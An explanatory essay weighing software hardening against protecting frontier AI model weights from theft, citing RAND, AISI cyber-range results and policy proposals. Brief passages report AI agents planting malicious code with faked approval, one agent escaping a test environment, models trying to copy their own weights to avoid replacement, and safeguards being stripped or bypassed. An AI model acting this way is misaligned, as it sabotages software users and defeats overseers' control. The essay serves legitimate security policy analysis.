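# Hardening Critical Software Against Attackers With Stolen AI Models

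## Stolen models, software flaws and how a fix reaches users

Hardening software means changing it so that attacks on it fail or take more effort. Engineers have done this for decades, and AI became relevant to it when models got good at breaking software. A frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available at the time, can now find mistakes that human reviewers missed for years and write code to exploit them. A state or criminal group that stole such a model could use it this way almost at once. Some people in AI policy and computer security therefore propose that defenders use the same models now to find and fix flaws in the software that hospitals, banks and power grids run on, so that a stolen model would be less useful to the thief. Whether that would work depends on how well AI companies guard their models and on how fixes get from a program's author to the computers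 that need them.

### What a thief gains, and still needs

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in files that total several terabytes for the largest models, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than using it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and three words make about four tokens). At that rate, a billion tokens would cost under $5,000. These prices are for 2024 models.

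A paying customer uses the same weights as a thief would, but only through the developer's controls. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had identical weights, according to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with more classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer classifiers and went only to organisations invited into Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure critical software. Somebody who copied the files could have used the model without classifiers or an invitation.

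A thief who runs a stolen model also avoids the developer's monitoring. Anthropic is moving towards keeping 30 days of customer data for its most capable models, because a hacking campaign can consist of requests that each look harmless. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described operations it had detected and disrupted over six months, some of them by suspected state-sponsored groups. It could do so because the attackers were using its service. If they had been running a stolen copy in someone else's data centre, Anthropic could not have monitored their requests or closed their accounts.

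A stolen copy still includes the refusals that developers train into the weights themselves. But Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, pointed out in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief can remove them by fine-tuning the model, that is, training it a little further on examples of the forbidden behaviour.

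The thief still needs computing power, some knowledge of the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into) and people who know how to run it. Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. That is surely right for a state. A criminal gang would find it harder, because a model of several terabytes needs a rack of specialised processors, and the gang would probably have to rent them from a company that might notice.

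It would also need skilled hackers, though fewer than in the past. The SolarWinds attack began in 2019, and investigators attribute it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Human operators directed each of its more than 200 intrusions by hand. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

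A stolen model also becomes outdated as its developer builds better ones. Nevo thought this mattered for economic competition between countries but hardly at all for abuse, because a model that can do something terrible can still do it after its successor comes out. For attacks on software, this is true only while the flaws the model can find are still there, and hardening aims to remove them.

### RAND's security levels

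RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to staging an armed break-in. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
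| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that let staff use the weights but make copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
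| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in live service; eight layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be reached, and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed widely about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation.

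Insiders are a large part of the difficulty. Nevo gave the example of a company where 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure of each one. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. This is why RAND is interested in reducing the number of people who can read the files. Its experts also disagreed about this, and some thought that a cut to a few dozen people was neither necessary nor feasible.

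### Where developers stood in 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a programme meant to protect weights against most non-state attackers. One of the ten controls it listed caps the rate at which data can leave sensitive networks, so that copying terabytes takes long enough for someone to notice. Another requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. The company excluded three groups from the programme's scope: state programmes that target it specifically, around ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, standing access to the systems that process weights. It wrote that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic doesn't grade itself on RAND's scale, but the programme looks like SL3, except that it leaves out some of the insiders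 SL3 covers.

Six months later the position had not changed. According to the blogger's account of the August report, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop state attackers armed with new zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers). OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra, including stronger weight protections and encryption, and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet them. The list doesn't specify which class of attacker the measures should defeat, so it is hard to place on the scale. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off training its next model in November. Dario Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave better security and alignment as the reason, and he said that no incident had prompted the delay.

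As of early December 2026, no theft of frontier weights by an outside attacker appears to have become public, but leaks have. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The closest incident in 2026 exposed access to models but not their weights. In April, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

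The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. The SolarWinds attackers were inside their victims' networks for about 14 months before anyone caught them.

### Other routes to the same capability

An attacker can get a comparable model without stealing one. One way is distillation, in which a company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. MeriTalk reported that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this to American models since at least late 2024, drawing billions of tokens over millions of interactions. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* says Anthropic had already traced about 16 million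 exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three of the six. An attacker can also download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. The blogger considers GLM 5.3, which is free, equal to Mythos 5, but that is one person's opinion, and the best open-weight models generally trail the frontier by some months. A rival can also develop the capability independently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as the company's first model at its "Critical" level of cyber capability, about five months after contractors were misusing Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A state could do the same in secret, which Anthropic has suggested may be the most dangerous case.

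Better security for model weights doesn't prevent open-weight release or independent development, but hardened software resists attackers wherever they got their model. Anthropic also expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it makes its models harder to imitate or use anonymously.

### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to make the software do something it should not. Many of the flaws that matter most are in open-source code, which anyone may read, copy and build into a product, usually for free. Companies rely on this code because many of them need to solve the same problems. Every program that connects to a website must encrypt the traffic, and new encryption code will probably be worse than code that thousands of engineers have already used and examined. So a company that makes a hospital system uses a library, which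 is ready-made code that other programs can call. That library calls other libraries, so the finished product includes code written by people nobody at the company has heard of.

OpenSSL, a leading library for encrypting internet connections, had 21 high-severity vulnerabilities in nine years by RAND's count, and each could have affected a large part of the internet at once. The maintainers of such projects, who decide what goes into the code, are often volunteers. They have no contract with the hospital and usually don't know that it uses their work.

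In an invented example, a contributor to a library that decompresses X-ray images adds support for a new file format in June 2019. The new code reads the image's width and height from the file and multiplies them to calculate how much memory to set aside, at one byte per pixel. It stores the result as a 32-bit number, which can be at most 4,294,967,295. An image listed as 65,536 by 65,537 pixels needs 4,295,032,832 bytes, so the number rolls over like an old car's odometer, to 65,536. The program sets aside that many bytes and starts writing an image 65,537 times that size. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including data that controls what the program does next, and an attacker who made the file can choose what is written there. The maintainer tries the new code on ordinary X-rays, finds that it works and accepts it.

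This flaw was an accident, but an attacker can also plant one at this stage. An AI agent tried to do so in a real open-source project in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing several models with internet access and their usual safeguards off. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to fake approval for the change.

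For almost seven years nobody notices the mistake. If an attacker finds it in that time, it is a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix because the software's makers do not know about it. The attacker still has to write an exploit, the code or procedure that makes use of the flaw. Here it would be an X-ray file that takes over the computer of whoever opens it, and it would work on every installation, even fully updated ones. In May 2026 Google confirmed the first known case of criminals using an AI model both to find a zero-day and to write the exploit, The Next Web reported. The exploit got around two-factor login, and the criminals used it before any defender knew of the flaw.

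In the invented case, a researcher finds the flaw first, on 2 March 2026, and writes to the maintainer privately. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder publishes details only after a fix or a set time. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a capable attacker who breaks into the channels for such reports gets a continuous stream of zero-days. Nevo also said that Chinese rules require any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its own hackers.

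The maintainer has a day job and opens the message two weeks later. They then triage the report, checking whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and whether somebody has already reported it. This takes until the end of March, and anyone who found the flaw independently can keep exploiting it in the meantime.

The patch, the change that removes the flaw, is four lines that check the multiplication before the program sets memory aside. The maintainer puts it in the project's public code on 14 April and releases a new version two days later. The flaw is no longer a zero-day, but for many users the danger goes up, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what the four lines prevent. An attacker who could never have found the flaw may well be able to do this, and a stolen model would make it easier still. Publishing a fix begins the patch gap, which lasts until the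 fix is installed on the systems that need it.

The hospital gets its software from a distributor, which assembles thousands of open-source packages into an operating system, rather than from the maintainer. The distributor sends out the repaired library on 21 April. This doesn't fix the X-ray viewer, because its manufacturer copied the old library into it years ago. The manufacturer must notice the problem, rebuild the viewer and test it, and it ships an update on 30 June. An attacker can also corrupt the update itself. In the SolarWinds attack, 18,000 organisations installed a back door because it arrived as an ordinary update from a supplier they trusted.

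The hospital installs the new viewer on 12 October, when the radiology department can spare the machines. The patch gap has lasted 181 days, and an attacker could have used the publicly described flaw throughout. Real gaps can be far longer. The break-in at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw on an employee's home computer that could have been patched more than two years earlier. RAND noted that the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware were still getting into systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws catalogued from 2010 to 2012, and had reportedly made $5.9 million.

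## The case for hardening software while defenders have a head start

At the invented hospital, a fix took 181 days to get from the library's public code to the X-ray viewer. In 2026, defenders with early access to a new hacking capability had about five months before anyone could download a comparable model. Those periods are uncomfortably close, which supporters of hardening see as a reason to hurry.

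The argument for hardening software now has four premises. Attackers will get the capability whether or not anyone steals a model. Defenders can use the same capability to find flaws. Removing a flaw stops every attacker who would have used it, however they got their model. And defenders have the capability long enough before most attackers do to make a real difference. The premise about removing flaws is nearly true by definition, since nobody can exploit a flaw that isn't there, but the other three are empirical. Even that premise holds only for computers on which someone has installed the fix, and a better model may find a flaw that an earlier one missed.

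### Why keeping the capability from attackers gets harder

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* between policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best models of the day, and policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. She points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any given level falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example. The computing to train it cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

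A government that wants to keep a fixed capability away from attackers therefore has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs need less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough. Inspectors who began with enrichment plants would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner objects to relying on these measures indefinitely, not to the measures themselves.

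In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan add that such a policy is brittle because it depends on one chokepoint. A breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared for that. Nuclear controls had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium. For AI, they think, real enforcement would mean licensing model releases and restricting both open weights and paid access to capable models. They ask whether the policy's advocates would also limit the movement of researchers between countries.

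Stolen weights can also never be recalled. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same point about weights that developers release. Theft prevention therefore has to work every time, whereas a hospital that fails to patch its software mostly harms itself and its patients.

The prediction that the capability would spread has held up well so far. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. By 29 September, another Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), said that such models had arrived. In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the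 exact rate hardly matters because the model's weights are open, so users can remove the safeguards.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cybersecurity, she suggests teaching infrastructure operators what is coming, building the best models into defensive products before attackers have equivalents, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She says she isn't a security expert and that these suggestions are only a sketch.

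Developers can lengthen a buffer by keeping their best models private for a while, which delays its end. Researchers can also bring its start forward by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner supports both, so her position is compatible with guarding weights, which she sees as a way to give defenders time to prepare.

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. They sort adaptation measures into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to when they act. Suppose a criminal gang uses a stolen model to find a flaw in a hospital's X-ray viewer. Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through agreements between countries to prosecute hackers. Defence makes an attempted attack fail, in this case by patching the viewer before the gang can exploit the flaw. Remedy limits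 the harm after the gang has got in. For example, the radiologists might switch to a separate backup system while engineers restore the network.

Hardening mostly counts as defence in this scheme. Remedy matters too, because it helps even when defenders missed the flaw or the hospital never installed the fix. Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme as a way of generating ideas and don't say which measures are worth their cost. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models, and they recommend releasing models in stages to give society more time to adapt.

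### Whether defenders can use the same tools

Kapoor and Narayanan base their optimism on the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and for years fuzzers have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, because defenders had the same programs as attackers and deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan think language models could also become mainly defensive tools if governments and companies pay for the work.

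They admit that earlier transitions were rough. When worms first spread across the internet, the balance between attack and defence broke down for a time, and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

There is already strong evidence that models help defenders find flaws. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the programme's first weeks. Defenders may not even need the most restricted models, since Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. But attackers could presumably do so too.

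Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that AI won't strengthen defence automatically. It argues that if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can install patches.

### How long the head start is

Open-weight models are roughly six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, according to the best recent measurement, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch combines results from several tests into a single score. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 160, the highest of any open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and Mythos Preview 165 in April. The gap is approximate because some of the scores come from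 only a few tests, but other estimates are similar. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) puts the usual lag at about eight months.

That is much shorter than the couple of years Toner had in mind for capabilities to reach a laptop, though GLM-5.3 needs far more than a laptop. She did warn that a buffer might be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. She wrote "I don't particularly like our chances" if several dangers arrived together within a few years.

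It is hard to tell whether the 2026 head start did much good. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) revisited his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He had reasoned that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. Then, in late October, a wave of critical flaws surfaced in widely used software, including GitLab, where many companies keep their code. People called it "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

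The quiet in September is poor evidence about April, because by September defenders had had about five months to make repairs. October's disclosures are more informative. Some were probably defenders' own discoveries, which hardening should produce. But the disclosures also show that many serious flaws had survived the head start, and by then attackers had a model good enough to look for them.

### Operation Patchlight

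*Operation Patchlight* (2025) is an unusually specific plan for using a head start. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, wrote it for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It came out eight months before Mythos Preview. The plan has two parts, "fix" and "empower", which address different market failures.

"Fix" is about open-source code. An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular library can make millions from one ransomware attack. The benefit of removing the flaw is spread across everyone who uses the library, so each user can hope that someone else will look for it, and too few people do. Brundage wanted the federal government to get American AI companies to give important maintainers early access to each new generation of models, free or at low cost. A company could provide credits or premium accounts, or scan the maintainers' code for them with a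 model it hadn't yet released. In return, the government could offer, for example, faster approval of data centre sites.

Many maintainers would not have time to use the access, so "fix" also includes money for non-profit organisations that work on open-source security: $100 million for the rest of 2025, $300 million for 2026 and $1 billion for 2027. The organisations would use it to run large AI searches for flaws, draft patches, and pay people to prioritise projects, check the results by hand and contact the maintainers. The plan is modelled on Alpha-Omega, an existing programme whose funding had been in the low millions.

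"Empower" is about the people who have to install the fixes. A power plant or hospital may have only one administrator or a small team, and little money. Security start-ups would rather sell to large corporations that buy many licences, so few build tools for these customers. Brundage proposed $1 billion in quick grants for companies and non-profits that would build such tools. He imagined an assistant that works through email and chat, suggests changes when a new patch clashes with other software, and writes the documentation.

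The two parts add up to $2.4 billion over three years, which could come from any mix of government, philanthropy and industry. AI companies would also provide at least $1 billion a year for five years in free or discounted use of their models, for tools that infrastructure defenders use. This would cost the companies less than the full price, because they sell that usage at a profit. With these credits valued at full price, most of the plan's value goes to "empower". This makes sense because the plan cites an average of 491 days for critical security updates to reach hospital equipment, and a six-month head start is of little use if fixes take that long to install.

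According to the plan, more investment in patching should shut out low-end attackers, but shutting out the most capable ones would depend on combining Patchlight with other projects such as the Great Refactor, a proposal to rewrite fragile code in safer languages. The states most able to steal a frontier model are among the most capable attackers, so Patchlight alone would probably do less against them than against criminal gangs.

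The federal government does not appear to have funded the plan. After a White House order on AI and security in June 2026, CSIS was still asking Congress for money to help open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, has a smaller programme that resembles "empower". It is investing more than $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, but it had begun planning this before Patchlight came out. AI companies did provide early access, through programmes they designed themselves.

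### Differential access

Ee and Kraprayoon call this kind of arrangement "differential access", a term they introduced in a 2025 report. It means shaping who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers, for example by giving defenders a model earlier, more cheaply or with fewer restrictions. The strategy includes getting defenders to use these capabilities as well as keeping them from attackers, and Ee and Kraprayoon think companies have focused too much on keeping them from attackers.

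On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on the risks and abilities of Mythos Preview but withheld the model from the public, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. About 50 organisations got access at first, and in June the company announced around 150 more, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Limiting access this way gives the model to organisations where each repair protects the most users, and leaves fewer accounts for an attacker to break into.

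OpenAI opened its programme to more people, including vetted independent researchers, and gave different groups different levels of access. It called this "controlled acceleration". According to Axios, OpenAI made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June. Wider access lets more defenders examine more code, including code that no large company maintains. But OpenAI also has to vet more people, and any of them could misuse the model or lose control of an account.

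The better strategy depends a good deal on how long the head start lasts. If attackers will have an equivalent model in six months anyway, a narrow release prevents little misuse and leaves many defenders waiting. A two-year lead would strengthen the case for a narrow release. Z.ai gave defenders hardly any lead. It released GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

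Ee and Kraprayoon mention that restricting access to a model delays beneficial uses and makes the developer's claims about it hard to check. They also doubt that access alone achieves much, since a water utility, for example, can't simply drop a new model into its operations. They want a government-backed effort, like the one that sped up Covid-19 vaccines, to identify which defenders need help first, turn models into tools those defenders can use and send engineers to install them.

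### Theft and the head start

Most of these authors write about diffusion in general. Kapoor and Narayanan don't discuss weight theft, and neither does Operation Patchlight. Toner mentions it only in passing. Bernardi and colleagues give it a short paragraph, noting that a developer's safeguards may not hold if the weights leak. Ee and Kraprayoon mention stealing capabilities through distillation. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt address weight theft most directly, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. They list it among the ways foreign or criminal actors could get these capabilities, and they warn that a model restricted to selected defenders becomes a valuable target.

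The difference matters because a thief doesn't have to wait six to seven months for open-weight models to catch up. Someone who steals weights gets the current model, and might get it before any outside defender does, because developers test models internally first. Against that thief, the fixes people have already installed matter most. Defenders may keep their head start against other attackers if the thief is a state, which would have good reason to keep its copy secret, but a criminal group might sell or publish it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt therefore want the government's access agreements with AI developers to include help with securing the weights.

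## The case for guarding the weights because hardening comes too late

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights can use the model to search for software flaws the same day, while hospitals, councils and small firms may need years to become harder to attack. On this view, money and attention should go first to securing the few companies whose weights are worth stealing. Most of the writers who supply the arguments were discussing AI and hacking in general. None of them thinks hardening is useless, but they give reason to doubt how much of it can happen in time.

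### A few companies or millions of organisations

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each can keep its weights in a few well-guarded places. The software that a stolen model could attack runs in millions of organisations. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls modern software "dense" with vulnerabilities, and an attacker needs only one that works. Nobody can currently find and fix them all, so defenders fix the worst and hope that attackers will struggle to find the rest, but a frontier model makes those easier to find.

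Preventing theft also prevents harms that have nothing to do with software flaws. A criminal could use a stolen model to write fraudulent emails or get advice on making a biological weapon, and patching software such as an X-ray viewer would not prevent either. Withers wrote in 2025 that experts generally agreed AI had so far helped hackers most with deceiving people.

Supporters of hardening can reply that a short list of targets is only an advantage if someone can defend them, and Anthropic itself says no developer can yet do that against well-equipped states. Developers have also had trouble containing their own models. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Nobody stole weights, but OpenAI's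 isolation measures failed. Withers adds that the insider could be the model itself. In simulations, most leading models sometimes tried to copy their own weights to an outside server when they learned that a model with different goals might replace them.

One way in is usually not enough for an attacker, who must then pass through several other computers to reach anything valuable and can be stopped at any point. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting through each. If the chances are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If a better model raises the chance to 99% per step, the attack succeeds about 90% of the time.

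### Simulated attacks on whole networks

AISI has measured how far models get through such a sequence by having them attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. In the first range, The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

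In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology (computers that control physical equipment).

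Both networks were easy targets. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

| Network | Results published | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
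| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
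| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run on Zero Energy took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test is a better guide to what a thief could do than to what a paying customer could.

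Zero Energy was still less well defended than a well-run company would be. Its machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system was responding to alerts, and 15 hours is long enough for a competent team to notice something. Some built-in Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The machines also had none of the patches issued since September, so the result doesn't show how much the autumn's fixes helped. But AISI expects that the models would have been more effective with better tools, a larger budget or a human guide.

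For hardening, the pace of improvement is as worrying as the result. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold over a two-year security programme. AISI doesn't offer the trend as a forecast, and its estimate rests on few models and few long tasks. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above the trend.

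### The cost of searching everything

Withers' most original argument is about the cost of inference, which means running a trained model. An ordinary virus scanner costs almost nothing to run on one more computer, so defenders can run it everywhere. A frontier model costs money every time it runs, and it finds more the longer it runs. The defender's costs therefore grow with the amount of software to protect, while an attacker can spend heavily on one small part of it.

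Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital group uses 5,000 pieces of software and that searching each one thoroughly for flaws costs $100. The group would spend $500,000 to search them all. An attacker who searches only the 50 most promising would spend $5,000, and needs a usable flaw in only one.

Withers himself raises the obvious objection that AI gets cheaper. The price of a given level of capability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. At that rate, the hospital group's search would cost $50,000 after one year and $5,000 after two. The attacker's bill would fall just as fast, but the hundredfold difference hardly matters once the hospitals can afford to search everything. Withers answers that by then a newer and more expensive model will find flaws the old one missed, because complex software contains a practically inexhaustible supply of them. His argument therefore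 depends on the best models staying expensive and the flaws not running out.

Prices since then support Withers' figure for older capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared pairs of models with similar ability on tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. At that rate, the price would fall about fifteenfold in a year. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, which was five months older. These are list prices from different companies, so the differences probably reflect profit margins as well as technical progress.

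A full 100-million-token attempt on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. But V4-Pro didn't get as far through The Last Ones as an Anthropic model released seven months earlier.

The best capability did get more expensive, as Withers expected. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or roughly $2.30 per million tokens, against $0.85 for the Opus models. But that run cost 61% less than GPT-6 Astra's median run on the same network, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than three months before AISI published the results. At $168 a run, a hospital could attack its own network every week for under $9,000 a year. Searching all the code the hospital depends on would cost far more, though thousands of organisations use the same libraries and could share the cost.

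Computing costs are therefore a weaker reason for pessimism than they were in 2025, but expert time is a stronger one. AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens in total when it used models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, and one model found a serious multi-step attack for under £150. But AISI needed its most experienced engineers to sort the important reports from the noise. An attacker can often check whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it, while a defender has to check every report and then repair the system without breaking it.

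Withers also argues that a criminal loses little when a model fails, whereas a hospital may have to cancel operations if an automated fix goes wrong. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Aspen Digital replies that defenders as a group have more people, more computing power and legitimate access to their own systems. It concedes that these advantages don't automatically improve security, and wants the government to provide training and help with checking results, as well as models.

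### Organisations that lag in security

Many organisations have no experienced engineers to do the sorting. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organisations". These organisations depend on old software, have too few security staff and install fixes slowly. Murphy and Stone think debates about whether AI favours attack or defence usually assume a defender like Google, which will spend whatever it takes and can change its systems quickly. Most companies are not like that. A UK government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

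Companies' neglect of security is partly a reasonable bet. Skilled attackers are few and vulnerable companies are many, so a company that spends little on security will probably avoid an attack for another year. If it is attacked, its customers suffer much of the harm, such as identity theft when their records leak. Companies tend to raise their security budgets after an attack.

The 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax shows that knowing about a danger may not be enough to prevent it. Years earlier, an audit had found eight problems with how Equifax installed patches and recommended automated tools and a complete inventory of its systems. Equifax largely failed to act on the audit. When a critical flaw in a component it used for web applications became public in March 2017, staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through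 that application in May, and Equifax didn't notice until the end of July. The attackers took records on about 148 million Americans.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to make this bet much worse. Attackers will need less skilled labour for each target, so more companies will be worth attacking. People without training will be able to attack, and investigators will find it harder to identify attackers, because an AI system shows fewer of the personal habits that identify human hackers. Attackers will also turn published fixes into working exploits sooner. Aspen Digital cites figures suggesting that this has already happened: the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack is now under a day, while organisations take a median of 43 days to deal fully with flaws that the US government lists as under attack.

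AI helps these organisations too, but unevenly. If Microsoft or Google uses a model to remove flaws from its products, every customer benefits once the update is installed. An AI inventory tool might well have found Equifax's forgotten application. But every network is different, so somebody has to fit such a tool to each one, which takes money and staff these organisations lack. If attacks rise everywhere at once, these organisations will also be competing for the same few experts.

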